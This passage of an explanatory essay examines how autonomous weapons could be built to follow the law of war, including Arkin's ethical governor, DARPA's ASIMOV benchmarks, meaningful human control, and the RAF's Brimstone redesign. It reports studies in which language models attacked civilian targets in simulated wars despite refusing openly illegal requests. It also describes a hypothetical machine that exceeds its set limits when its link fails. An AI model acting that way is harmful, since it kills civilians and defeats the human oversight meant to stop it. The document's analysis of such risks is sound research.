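1. Is the target a Soviet-made T-80 tank?
2. Is it in an authorised free-fire zone?
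3. Are there any friendly units within 200 metres?
4. Are there any civilians within 200 metres?

If the answers are yes, yes, no and no, the robot fires without human input. If it detects civilians, its program could require human input.

### A tank in the desert and a fighter behind a child

Suppose an armed robot finds a T-80 tank alone in open desert. It can compare the tank's shape with stored images, determine the tank's location, pick up signals from friendly units and scan the area for people. Engineers can test how accurate these measurements are. But even in this easy case, the tank's shape may not show which side it is on, because Russia and Ukraine have both fought with T-80s. None of these checks would reveal that the crew was trying to surrender, either.

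Suppose a man with a rifle is crouching behind a child in a doorway. The robot can measure where he is and detect the child. But whether he is an enemy fighter depends on what he is doing and why, since he could be a father guarding his home. Even if he is a fighter, the child's presence alone doesn't make an attack unlawful, because the law of war allows some attacks that might harm civilians. Soldiers would have to judge whether he was about to kill someone, whether they could wait, and whether the likely harm to the child was excessive.

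| Step | Tank in the desert | Fighter behind a child |
|---|---|---|
| Is it an enemy target? | Measurement, if only the enemy has T-80s | Judgment about behaviour and intent |
| Is it in the zone? | Measurement | Measurement |
| Are friendly units nearby? | Measurement | Measurement |
| Are civilians nearby? | Measurement: none | Measurement: one |
| Would the harm to civilians be excessive? | Does not arise | Judgment |

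Singer doubted that robots could answer such questions any more easily than the politicians and lawyers who argue about them at length. The checklist can only refer these questions to a person, which works if the radio link is intact and there is time to wait.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who expects machines to obey the law of war better than soldiers do, worked out a much more detailed design with colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The US Army funded the work. Soldiers who kill civilians often say they were defending themselves. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) argues that a robot need not kill civilians to protect itself, because its designers can make it put their lives ahead of its own survival.

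Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe the central component, an "ethical governor" named after the device that kept steam engines running at a safe speed. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. The weapon may fire only if four conditions hold:

1. The sensors have identified the target with enough certainty. If they have not, the robot can try to get a better look.
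2. The attack would violate no active prohibition. Prohibitions come from the law of war and from the rules of engagement, a military's own orders about when its forces may use force.
3. At least one active obligation requires the attack. Obligations come only from the rules of engagement.
4. The software can find a weapon and a release point that keep the expected harm to civilians within a limit, which depends on how important the target is.

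The governor is stricter than the law because it requires an obligation to attack, while the law merely permits attacks on combatants. How much protection this gives depends on the robot's orders. A robot with this governor would not have attacked the girl with the goats whom Scharre's team met in Afghanistan, unless its orders told it to attack enemy lookouts or every enemy combatant.

### A funeral and a convoy

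Arkin's team based a simulation on a 2006 incident in which the American military declined to bomb a group of Taliban fighters at a funeral. In the simulation, an uncrewed aircraft on patrol identifies a group of enemy fighters in a cemetery, inside a zone where it has permission to attack. The researchers set its control software to attack every enemy it identifies, so the software proposes a strike.

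The governor turns the sensor and map data into simple statements: the target is identified, it is inside the zone, and it is near a cultural landmark. It then checks these against its prohibitions, one of which applies whenever an identified target is near a cultural landmark. Both conditions are met, so the governor blocks the strike and reports which rule it applied. It does not need to check whether an obligation applies or estimate how many people the strike might kill.

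In a second simulation, the software reaches the step where it estimates civilian harm. An enemy convoy is between a hospital, an apartment building and a lone taxi. No prohibition rules out every possible strike, and the aircraft's orders require it to attack convoys. The software tests different points for dropping a bomb. It rejects those that would damage the hospital, which is prohibited, or the apartment building, because too many people would die for a target of this importance. It then finds a point that spares both buildings but could kill whoever is in the taxi, and it approves the attack.

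The researchers, not the software, had decided that the convoy was worth this risk. They had rated the importance of targets from one to five and drawn up a table of how much civilian harm each rating allowed, using made-up values. They had set the software to start with the most effective weapon and try a weaker one only if the harm exceeded the limit. The bomb had a 90 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy and the missile only 20 per cent. Because the bomb met the limit, the software never checked whether a missile could have spared the taxi.

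These tests showed that the governor applies its rules as written when the statements it receives are true, but not that a real aircraft could produce true statements, because the simulation supplied the fighters and the cemetery. Arkin and colleagues assumed that accurate identification would become possible, but acknowledged that the technology of the time could not yet achieve it in most situations. Arkin told Hyman, a science writer, that researchers who hand in such a project get "little or no feedback" from the Pentagon.

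### A variable called guilt

The governor can approve an attack that turns out worse than expected. A second component, the ethical adaptor, is meant to limit what happens next. After each attack it compares the harm the robot observes with the harm it predicted, and adds to a running score that the researchers call guilt. They stress that the word does not mean that the robot feels anything.

Four kinds of harm count: friendly casualties, civilian casualties, civilian casualties beyond what the target's importance allowed, and damage to civilian buildings beyond that limit. In simplified form, the calculation is:

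added guilt = a × (H − θ)

Here H is the weighted total of the harm, θ is a threshold set for each robot, and a is a factor between 0 and 1 that falls as the mission becomes more important. As the score rises, the robot loses its weapons, starting with the most destructive. At the maximum score, it cannot fire until people have reviewed the mission, but it can still do reconnaissance.

This circuit breaker could stop a faulty weapon from repeating a mistake many times, but the factor for importance weakens it. Suppose an attack causes harm of 60 and the robot's threshold is 20, so the excess harm is 40. With a factor of 0.75, the attack adds 30 points of guilt. With a factor of 0.25, it adds only 10. On the missions its commanders cared about most, the robot could therefore do three times as much excess harm before it lost its weapons.

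The adaptor also relies on the robot to correctly identify what it has done. A robot that mistakes farmers for fighters and kills them may record a success unless somebody on the ground corrects it.

### Accepting and overriding the rules

Arkin's design also includes a "responsibility advisor", which operators must use before a mission. It checks who they are and when they were trained, then shows them each obligation in plain language, with related cases from the news. They must accept the obligations one by one, review any prohibitions that have changed since their training, and type their names to take responsibility.

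In the one test that Arkin and colleagues reported in 2009, an experimenter played an inexperienced user, and the advisor displayed the right rules for two missions. They had not yet tested whether the advisor made operators more likely to follow the law. People often accept a website's terms and conditions without reading them, which is a reason to doubt that it would. The typed name could also help create a moral crumple zone if the operator had no say in the rules and no good way to check them.

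Operators can overrule the governor, but the design makes it much harder to start an attack than to stop one. One person can stop an attack immediately, without explaining why. If the governor has blocked an attack, the system first shows the operator which rules the attack would break, and two authorised people must then each send a code to force it. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities.

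An override reverses the governor's current decision, which is a flaw that a real weapon would need to avoid. If the governor withdrew permission just before an operator pressed override to stop an attack, the command would restore permission to fire unless the two-person check blocked it. A separate stop command would be safer. Arkin's team also suggested leaving out the power to force an attack.

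### Measuring a weapon's ethics

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is trying to measure how well autonomous weapons could follow such norms. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts under a programme called ASIMOV, which aims to produce benchmarks for how ethically difficult a mission is and how ready a system is to carry it out. The programme does not build weapons or write their software. Its manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

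Arkin is working on one of these projects with the arms company Lockheed Martin. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues propose a score made up of a number and optional letters. Zero means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers mean it does better. The letters give credit for doing more than the law requires, for example by deliberately reducing civilian harm further. The convoy beside the hospital appears again as a mission that testers could vary in many simulations, but the paper reports no results.

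*REBAR* (2026) reports similar readiness scores for the software of a simulated drone, tested in 215 combinations of daylight, rain, fog and altitude. The software was good at recognising objects and usually accomplished its mission. But it scored poorly on refraining from marking targets near civilian bystanders, even in easy conditions, and the researchers concluded that it should not be deployed where bystanders were likely. A single average score could have hidden this failure.

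### What language models do with the law of war

Someone has to translate every rule in Arkin's governor into logic. A large language model can process rules written in ordinary language, so researchers have begun to test whether such models answer questions about the law of war correctly and whether their outputs comply with it.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on American documents about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Average scores ranged from 81 to 95 per cent. The models did worst on moral reasoning and the treatment of prisoners. Most were small or already old, so the best models of late 2026 would probably score higher.

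A high score may be weak evidence that a model can make targeting judgments, though. One question describes an attack likely to kill 15 civilians, and the correct answer is that it may go ahead only if the harm is not excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions. A model can choose that answer without being able to judge whether 15 deaths would be excessive. Another question, about the paperwork for a senior officer's financial disclosure, is unrelated to targeting.

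Models are also good at refusing openly illegal requests. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which eight models received 322 prompts designed to make them violate the law of war, such as requests for advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90 per cent of the prompts.

Language models did much worse when they had to plan a war themselves. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in which three models chose military actions over many turns. All three attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. Meta's LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Google's Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90. The models also accepted more harm as the crises went on, with a measure of expected civilian casualties rising from an average of 16.5 in the early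 turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

All three experiments included OpenAI's GPT-4o. It answered about 95 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly and refused more than 98 per cent of the illegal requests, but it still attacked civilian objects in the simulations. The experiments used general-purpose models not adapted for military use, and newer models may behave better. Still, GPT-4o's results suggest that a military should test a model's behaviour over a long campaign as well as its answers to questions.

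*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945. It scored separately whether a model mentioned the relevant legal limits and whether its plan respected them. The best commercial models mostly complied, but small models built to run on limited hardware broke the law, at worst, in nearly 70 per cent of cases. Performance also fell sharply when the researchers compressed the models to save memory or removed information from the scenarios. Asking a model to reason step by step before deciding reduced violations.

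These results are a problem for drones, because a drone whose radio link is jammed cannot use a large model in a data centre. It has to rely on whatever model fits on board, and that model may have only seconds to reason.

### Where the rules run out

The simplest objection is that a rule is useless if the weapon misinterprets its sensor data. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons cannot understand subtle clues to human intentions. Arkin replies that sensors will improve and that a robot can hold its fire when it is uncertain. But that safeguard works only if the robot registers uncertainty when its classification may be wrong. Patriot's software classified a British jet as a missile, so a rule against shooting down friendly aircraft would not have helped. A result of "no civilians detected" also does not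 mean that there are none, since a camera cannot show a family inside a house.

Arkin's team kept machine learning out of the governor's rules so that people could read and correct them. But a weapon built today would probably use a neural network to recognise its targets. Even with a readable rule against attacking civilians, nobody could fully explain why the network had classified a particular man as a combatant.

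Better sensors help less with proportionality, because the law provides no formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) proposes that a weapon could use many simulations to determine how much weight to give proportionality and the protection of its own forces. But the method assumes that the weapon already has reliable scores for both, and scoring proportionality is most of the problem.

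Defenders can reply that soldiers have no common scale either, and that commanders already set numerical limits on expected civilian casualties. This reply is good as long as someone can revise the limit. Destroying a bridge might justify some risk to civilians while enemy tanks are about to cross it, but almost none once the tanks have gone. A weapon still using the earlier limit could follow its rules exactly and make a disproportionate attack.

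An enemy who learns the rules can also exploit them. If robots never fire within 200 metres of a civilian, fighters have a reason to keep civilians close. They could also paint red crosses on ammunition trucks. Both tricks are illegal and also work against human soldiers. But soldiers may notice that the same ambulance has driven past three times and that someone fired from it. Engineers could program a weapon to look for such behaviour, but only if they anticipated it.

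Finally, somebody has to choose the norms. According to DARPA's *ASIMOV* page, the programme is meant to test systems against "military operational values", and following the commander's intent is a key part of this. Obedience is useful under a careful commander, but it does not safeguard against a careless one. The law of war sets a minimum, but governments interpret it differently, and the people who control the software can change it.

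Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, would start by asking whether what we are doing is likely to lead to a more violent future. She thinks it is a mistake to start with how to make weapons comply with the law. Her question is the better one for a government deciding whether to build autonomous weapons, but once it has built them, a built-in rule against bombing hospitals is better than no rule.

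### Rules without a moral agent

A weapon built not to fire near hospitals can save lives without understanding why hospitals matter, just as a lift that will not move with its doors open protects its passengers without caring about them. To be a moral agent, the weapon would also have to weigh reasons, choose based on them and answer for its choice.

Arkin and colleagues contend that a robot that strictly obeys the law of war does show compassion, because the law already protects civilians and the wounded. But this equates compassion with compliance and leaves out mercy towards people whom the law allows soldiers to kill. In later work with Lockheed Martin, Arkin recognises this problem. He discusses child soldiers, whom a soldier may legally shoot in self-defence, and asks whether there is another way to deal with them.

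Software can also assess the people who can act as moral agents. DVIDS's *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) describes a training program at West Point, the US Army's academy, in which cadets decide how to use autonomous weapons alongside human teams. The program scores the ethics of their tactical decisions, and the cadets then discuss their reasoning. The program is meant to ensure that commanders understand what a weapon can and cannot do before they use it.

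### Refusing and authorising

A more modest design would let the machine block attacks but never authorise them. A person would choose the target as usual. The weapon would then check for a few signs that it should not attack, such as a red cross on a vehicle or a soldier with raised hands, and abort if it found one. C-RAM's no-fire sectors around friendly aircraft already work in much the same way.

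Engineers would only have to teach such a weapon to recognise a short list of signs, not to judge who is a legitimate target or how to weigh lives. The weapon could also help where a human fail-safe cannot. If a soldier surrenders after a drone has lost contact with its pilot, nobody can call the drone off, but the drone might recognise the raised hands and steer into a field.

A detector's risks depend on what it has the power to do. Suppose an army considers 1,200 attacks, 950 lawful and 250 unlawful. A careful officer approves all the lawful attacks and mistakenly approves 50 of the unlawful ones. The detector catches 60 per cent of unlawful attacks, whether or not the officer would have caught them, and wrongly blocks 4 per cent of lawful ones.

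| Who decides | Unlawful attacks | Lawful attacks that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | 50 | 950 |
| Machine alone | 100 | 912 |
| Officer approves, machine can refuse | 20 | 912 |

Although this machine is a worse judge than the officer, it would cut the number of unlawful attacks by more than half if its only power were to refuse attacks. Letting it authorise attacks would instead double the number of unlawful ones.

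The drawback is that 38 lawful attacks do not happen. Usually the target escapes and the army can try again, whereas nobody can undo a wrongful killing. Missile defence is an exception, because a machine that wrongly refuses to shoot down a missile could lead to the loss of a ship and its crew. An enemy could also exploit a refusal-only machine by faking the signs it looks for, but this could only protect the wrong people from it, while fooling a machine that authorises attacks might make it kill the wrong people.

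The advantage also depends on the officer continuing to check. Some of the staff who prepared the Minab strike reportedly expected Maven to flag bad intelligence. If the officer in the example reasoned the same way and approved all 1,200 attacks, the machine would still stop 60 per cent of the unlawful ones, but the other 100 would go ahead, as many as if the machine authorised attacks by itself.

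## How should a weapon be designed so that the human check is real?

A machine that can refuse attacks but not approve them is a useful safeguard as long as the officer who approves them keeps checking. Whether officers do so depends partly on engineers, who decide what the officer can see, how much time there is to look and whether the officer's refusal stops the weapon.

*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) borrows an example of a worthless human check from the philosopher Peter Asaro. A person sits in a room and presses a button to fire a weapon whenever a light bulb comes on, without knowing what the target is or why it is being attacked.

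### What "meaningful" has to exclude

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The group wanted operators to have adequate information about the target and its surroundings, to start each attack with a deliberate action, and to be accountable for the result. The next year, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control proposed a stricter standard. A commander would need full awareness of the target area, enough time to deliberate, and a way to call off the attack quickly.

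Horowitz and Scharre object that hardly any weapon in history meets the stricter standard. The crew of a catapult could not see everything near the target, and nobody could recall the stone. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, yet they consider that pilot to be in control. They propose three components instead:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
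2. Operators have enough information to ensure that the attack is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the military has trained its operators, so that they can control it effectively.

The third component matters because a careful decision is of little use if the weapon then does something else. Horowitz and Scharre cite the American directive's design requirements, which include safety mechanisms in hardware and software, realistic tests against opponents who adapt, displays that trained operators can understand, and limits on how long the weapon can operate.

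"Enough information" is the vaguest part of Horowitz and Scharre's standard. The commander who launches a Harpy knows the weapon, the area and perhaps the enemy's usual radar sites, but it is unclear whether that is enough for an attack six hours later. They also leave open whether a person must control each attack or can do so through general orders. Their catapult comparison is weaker for a weapon that flies for hours, because a catapult's stone lands within seconds, when whatever the crew knew at launch is probably still true. A longer delay between decision and impact makes it more important that someone can look again and call off the attack.

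### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, start from a theory of free will in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it is their own and responds to reasons. A person with a severe phobia of open spaces may see every reason to go outside and help someone, and still be unable to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an operator and a machine as a single decision process and set two conditions for control over it.

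The first is tracking, which means that what the system does must change when the morally relevant facts change. If the commander would cancel a strike because children were present, their presence must stop it. They illustrate a failure of tracking with software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It classified new pictures correctly, but only because most of the wolves were standing in snow, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

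A weapon could pass an accuracy test for equally bad reasons, for example if the enemy trucks in its training images were mostly on dirt roads. Testers can check for this by changing one thing at a time, such as putting a farmer's truck on the dirt road and an army truck on a motorway.

The second condition, tracing, is that the outcome can be traced back to at least one person who helped design or use the system. Drunk drivers may be unable to control the car when they crash, but they are responsible because they chose to drink and drive. Similarly, an operator with no time to intervene may be responsible for not checking beforehand whether the system would let them intervene. If the designers made that check impossible, they are responsible.

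A human in the loop is neither necessary nor sufficient for tracking. The Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado needed an operator's approval, but it failed the tracking condition because the outcome didn't depend on whether the aircraft was friendly. A weapon could meet the condition without human supervision if it reliably responded to the reasons of its designers or of lawmakers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that people can have meaningful control over a system and use it for evil ends.

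Their conditions help find faults in a design, but they do not set a threshold for how reliably a weapon must respond. A navy could not use them to decide whether to let a ship's gun fire automatically.

### Five levels and a strict default

In 2021 the lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini proposed rules that a navy could apply. They begin with three roles that a person must always keep:

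- As a fail-safe actor, the person prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive harm.
- As an accountability attractor, the person knows and decides enough for a court to hold them criminally responsible if the attack is unlawful.
- As a moral agency enactor, the person ensures that no machine takes decisions about people's lives, bodies or property.

The first and third resemble two of Scharre's roles, and the second makes accountability a role of its own.

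Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt that the same form of control can protect these roles in every weapon. The Dutch government held that commanders exercise enough control when they plan an attack, but this works badly for targets that appear later. A ban on all autonomy would rule out widely accepted defences against rockets. Supervision with a veto suits those defences, but a supervisor could not keep up with a very fast attacking weapon. They therefore adapt a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey and match the level of control to the use:

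| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack |
| L2 | Software suggests alternative targets and a person chooses among them |
| L3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack |
| L4 | Software selects and attacks while a person supervises and can abort |
| L5 | Software selects and attacks according to goals set beforehand, with no further human involvement |

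A human is in the loop at the first three levels, on the loop at L4 and out of it at L5.

If-then rules assign a level to each use. The "if" part covers what the weapon is for, including whether it defends or attacks, whether planners chose the targets in advance, and whether the targets include people. It also covers where the weapon operates, because civilians, friendly troops or enemy machines may be nearby. Finally, it covers whether the weapon learns, loiters or coordinates with a swarm, since each of these makes it less predictable. One rule might be that if a weapon only defends against objects and its surroundings are sufficiently structured, a person must supervise it at L4.

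Unless states have agreed on an exception, the weapon must operate at L1 or L2. Amoroso and Tamburrini would consider L4 only for defence against objects, and L3 for targets that planners had already chosen, because the operator then only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. L3 might also be enough for attacks on people in places without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert. They reject L5 unless the limits on area and time are so tight that the operator is really choosing the target. They count it as L1 when a pilot fires several missiles at a particular line of tanks and the missiles divide the tanks among themselves.

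Under the strict default, anyone who wants less human control has to argue for it, which is sensible when nobody yet knows how a new weapon fails. But the levels describe who does what, not how well they do it. In +972's account, the officers who spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's names were working at L3. If the screen had offered two names to choose from, they would have been at L2 and within the default, even if they thought no harder. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore also want operators to understand what the machine has detected, why it proposes a target and when it is likely to be wrong.

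### Three weapons

The table applies the model to a ship's missile defence, an anti-radar munition like Harpy, and a drone that hunts people in a town.

| Weapon | What it does | Where | How | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's missile defence | Shoots down missiles | Open sea with little air traffic | Follows fixed rules for a few seconds at a time | L4 |
| Loitering anti-radar munition | Attacks radars it finds | A wide area that may contain civilians | Searches for hours | L1 or L2 |
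| Drone in a town | Attacks people it finds | Among civilians | Recognises people with learned software | L1 or L2 |

A person would not have time to approve each shot if many missiles arrived together, so L4 is reasonable for the ship. The captain fulfils most of the moral agent's role when deciding to switch the system on.

The exception should not cover anything that might be a crewed aircraft, particularly near an air route like the one above the *Vincennes*. The ship also needs a second source of information, such as the tracks of known aircraft, in case its software misclassifies an aircraft as a missile, as Patriot's did.

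The anti-radar munition falls under the default because it looks for unplanned targets and loiters. A mobile radar travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could move 360 kilometres during a nine-hour search, possibly to the grounds of a hospital. To reach L2, the munition would need a camera and a data link to show a person the radars it had found. If the link failed, the munition would have to hold its fire.

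A commander could instead limit the search to ten minutes in a small area under surveillance. In that time the radar could move less than seven kilometres, and the attack might fit the narrow exception for L5. But the munition would lose its main advantage, the ability to wait for a radar crew to switch on their equipment.

Even L3 gives the operator too little control over the drone in the town, because software would select whom the operator considered killing. L1 is the safer of the two permitted levels, because an operator choosing between two suspects at L2 may not stop to ask whether either is a fighter.

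The levels do not cover what happens after the target is chosen. If a drone loses its link after the pilot has selected a man as the target, the attack still counts as L1, even if the man then surrenders. A rule for such drones should also require an abort function that works as close to impact as possible.

### How the RAF changed Brimstone

Britain designed the Brimstone missile during the Cold War to destroy armoured vehicles. A pilot could fire it into a designated area, where its radar would find a target. According to CSIS, it entered Royal Air Force service in March 2005. By then, Britain was fighting insurgents who moved among civilians.

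Defense Media Network explains that on Brimstone's radar, a school bus full of children looks much like a pickup truck full of fighters. The rules of engagement required a person to watch the target until impact, so the RAF could not use the missile as it was.

In 2007 the RAF issued an urgent requirement for a second seeker, which uses a laser. Somebody points the laser at the target, and the missile homes in on the reflected light. Engineers fitted the laser sensor behind a window in the nose, where it did not interfere with the radar, and the new version entered service in 2008. The manufacturer, MBDA, now offers it to other buyers with the same problem, and its *Brimstone 18* (2018) advertises an operator-in-the-loop capability "to meet restrictive rules of engagement".

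The redesign let crews use Brimstone at L1. Amoroso and Tamburrini regard the original version as a borderline case. Because it cannot loiter, a pilot would waste the missile by firing it into an area without being fairly sure a target was there. Still, the missile selected which vehicle to hit, so they would not make an exception for it.

Crews needed a way to see what the radar could not distinguish, and the missile needed a part that would respond to their choice of target. Telling crews to be more careful would not have solved the problem. The number of lives the change saved is harder to determine. The RAF Museum's *MBDA Brimstone* dates the missile's first operational use to 2009, so the original has no combat record for comparison.

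MBDA's *2023 BRIMSTONE datasheet* (2023) still lists the old mode, fire-and-forget attacks on several targets, as one of three. According to Think Defence, the Ministry of Defence said in October 2026 that clearances were in place to use the latest version of the missile on Protector, an uncrewed aircraft. Since a crew can change a missile's level by changing its mode, a government that wants to guarantee human control has to regulate each use or remove the old mode.

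### What the operator needs

A camera and a laser let an operator choose well, but people often accept a machine's answer even when they could check it. The accidents and experiments suggest six further requirements, though nobody has shown how well they work together on a weapon.

Operators need information that is independent of the machine's conclusion, such as a camera image of a target that the machine classified by radar. Designers could also have operators record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This takes longer, so it suits planned air strikes better than missile defence.

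If targets arrive faster than operators can properly check them, the software should let the queue grow and drop targets that nobody has reviewed, rather than shorten the checks.

An abort button can stop an attack only if the weapon is still far enough from its target when the order arrives. Suppose a drone is flying at 30 metres a second towards a man who surrenders. The pilot needs six seconds to notice and react, the signal takes one second, and the drone needs three more to turn away. The pilot can save the man only if he surrenders while the drone is at least 300 metres away. If jamming cuts the link once the drone is within 500 metres of him, the order has to arrive before then, so he must surrender while the drone is at least 710 metres away, almost 24 seconds before impact. The army should measure this interval under jamming before it tells anyone that the pilot can call off an attack.

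Limits on area, duration and ammunition are a backup in case the operator misses a failure. They work best if the weapon stops by itself when it reaches a limit, and if loosening a limit during an attack requires a second person's agreement.

People who hardly ever see an error stop looking for one, so trainers should plant some. They might label a civilian bus as a missile launcher in a simulator, or in a review queue with no weapon connected. Planted errors also measure how carefully people check. An operator who notices 90 per cent of errors will catch about 18 out of 20 planted ones, and an operator who notices 20 per cent will catch about four. In ordinary work the two may look identical, because both approve nearly everything when the machine is nearly always right. Armies would still need to test the method on weapons crews.

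Finally, commanders should judge a refusal by what the operator could see, not by what turned out to be true. If a vehicle seemed to have a red cross on its roof, refusing to attack it was reasonable even if it was carrying rockets. Designers can help by making refusal as quick as approval and by saving the picture the operator saw. Operators who refuse without looking should not be protected, since careless refusals can also kill people.

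### Control before the trigger

Larry Lewis, who has studied civilian casualties in American operations, thinks the debate focuses too much on the final decision to fire. In a report for the research organisation CNA (2018), Lewis attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification, and people, not autonomous weapons, made those mistakes.

In one of Lewis's examples, from Uruzgan province in February 2010, the crew of a Predator drone watched a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours. Analysts studying the same video reported that children were present, but the crew did not pass this on to the troops on the ground who had to decide. Helicopters attacked the vehicles, killing or wounding 23 civilians. Another hour to think would not have helped the troops, because they had not been told about the children.

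Before the Patriot crew shot down the American F/A-18 in 2003, an early-warning aircraft had identified the fighter as friendly, but nobody matched that report to Patriot's own track. Planners also had not set up safe corridors for aircraft returning to base. Taking either step might have saved the pilot before anyone gave the "ready" order.

From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan moved more of this work to the planning stage. Troops studied normal life in an area so they would be less likely to mistake it for a threat. Planners put snipers in position beforehand to reduce the need for artillery and bombs. Civilian casualties fell, with no apparent loss of military effectiveness. The force made several changes at once, so it is hard to know which helped most.

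Lewis also found that drone strikes in Afghanistan led to civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of strikes by crewed aircraft, despite the drones' good cameras and precise weapons. CNA blames a complicated chain of command and poor sharing of information. Lewis therefore argues that diplomats should try to reduce mistaken attacks through a "safety net" of planning, policy and testing, instead of insisting on a person at the trigger.

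This is a good argument for adding checks, but not for removing the last one. In Uruzgan, the helicopter pilots saw people running from the vehicles in the bright clothes that Afghan women often wear. They stopped firing and radioed that they might have hit civilians, which was too late to prevent the attack but kept it from getting worse. Even with better planning, planners also cannot see a child who walks into the street after the plan is complete.

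### Command instead of control

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people supervise autonomous weapons less closely. It argues that constant supervision fails when an enemy jams the link, and slows down machines that armies want for their speed. It would treat a machine more like a junior officer under "mission command", a practice with roots in the Prussian army. The commander sets the purpose and the acceptable risks, and the machine works out how to achieve the goal.

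Their fictional example is a robotic vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to report, with a recommendation, if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. The vehicle decides alone to slow down and raise less dust, because this adds only 2 or 3 per cent. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way around would add 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message does not get through. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it afterwards.

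That is a sensible outcome for an ambulance. But a weapon that exceeded its limits whenever it lost contact would be close to Scharre's fail-deadly setting, and it would be no use for a commander to approve a mistaken killing afterwards. Armies could still use the idea if they separated preferences, such as speed and route, from limits the machine may never relax, such as the list of permitted targets. S. Kate Devitt's earlier version of meaningful human command, proposed in 2023, is closer to this, because commanders give well-defined instructions in advance, much as patients do for their future medical care.

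Hepworth and colleagues deny that autonomy creates an accountability gap, because there is always a chain of people who decided to deploy the machine. They would ensure accountability at the level of the whole military unit. But a criminal court tries individuals, so an army would still have to record which person set each limit and who knew how the machine might interpret it.

### Centaurs and minotaurs

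Scharre prefers an arrangement he calls "centaur warfighting", in which people and machines do better together than either would alone by combining human judgement with the machine's speed and precision. His model for this is C-RAM, in which software tracks the incoming round and a person authorises the shot.

He took the idea from chess, where human partners once gave computers an advantage. That advantage has largely disappeared because the programs are now so strong that a person can rarely improve their moves. Chess is a poor guide to war, however, because its rules are fixed, both players can see the whole board, and a program can practise by playing millions of games.

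The human partner in chess also has only one job, which is to help find a better move. That job resembles the essential operator's role. Nobody in chess has to decide whether capturing a piece is morally acceptable, so the decline of human players is weak evidence about whether armies still need a moral agent.

Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect the opposite arrangement, in which AI makes the decisions and people carry them out. They compare this to a minotaur, which has a bull's head on a human body. They argue that AI has advanced faster than robotics. Software can already combine data from many sensors and rank targets, but robots struggle to cross mud, clear a building or load a gun. Amazon's warehouses work this way, with algorithms directing workers to the goods they need to collect.

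They think soldiers will drift into this role without being ordered to. An AI assistant with access to every drone and helmet camera will usually have more information than the soldier it advises. Ignoring its advice could get people killed, so soldiers will come to treat that advice as an order. They suspect that automation bias has already made C-RAM a minotaur, in which a person nearly always does what the machine recommends.

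Sparrow and Henschke see strong moral reasons for letting machines direct soldiers, because it could win battles and reduce deaths among friendly troops. They also feel that something is wrong with a machine sending people to die. They consider the Kantian objection that a machine would treat soldiers merely as tools, but concede that human commanders sometimes do too. American cadets seem to share their unease. In a 2024 study that Hepworth and colleagues cite, cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where people directed the machines than in teams where the machines were in charge.

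Their prediction does not fit every recent development. Most of Ukraine's ground robots are closer to centaurs, with a machine's body and a person steering by remote control. Sparrow and Henschke also accept that whether a team is a centaur or a minotaur depends on where we draw its boundary. A squad that takes directions from AI looks like a minotaur, but if a human officer sets the AI's objectives, the larger unit looks like a centaur.

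But the officer's position doesn't give the squad a real check. If AI sends a gun crew only coordinates and an order to fire, they cannot tell whether they are aiming at a tank or a school. They know almost as little as the person with the light bulb, even if a general chose the AI's goals carefully. To refuse an unlawful order, they would need to know what is at those coordinates and have a way to stop the attack without the order passing to the next gun.

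## What do governments and treaty talks now require of the human?

A gun crew that receives only coordinates can't tell whether an order is lawful, and few official rules would entitle them to know more. As of December 2026, neither American policy nor the weapons treaty under which states have held talks requires a person to approve each attack. The law of war applies to autonomous weapons like all others, but governments disagree about how much human involvement it requires. Their own texts tend to describe the amount with an adjective such as "appropriate".

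### What the Pentagon's directive demands

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and last changed it in 2023. It mainly requires that weapons be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it sets no fixed level. A captain who switches on a ship's missile defence may have exercised enough judgment for everything it shoots down in the next minute, while a drone that looks for people in a town may require a separate decision about each person.

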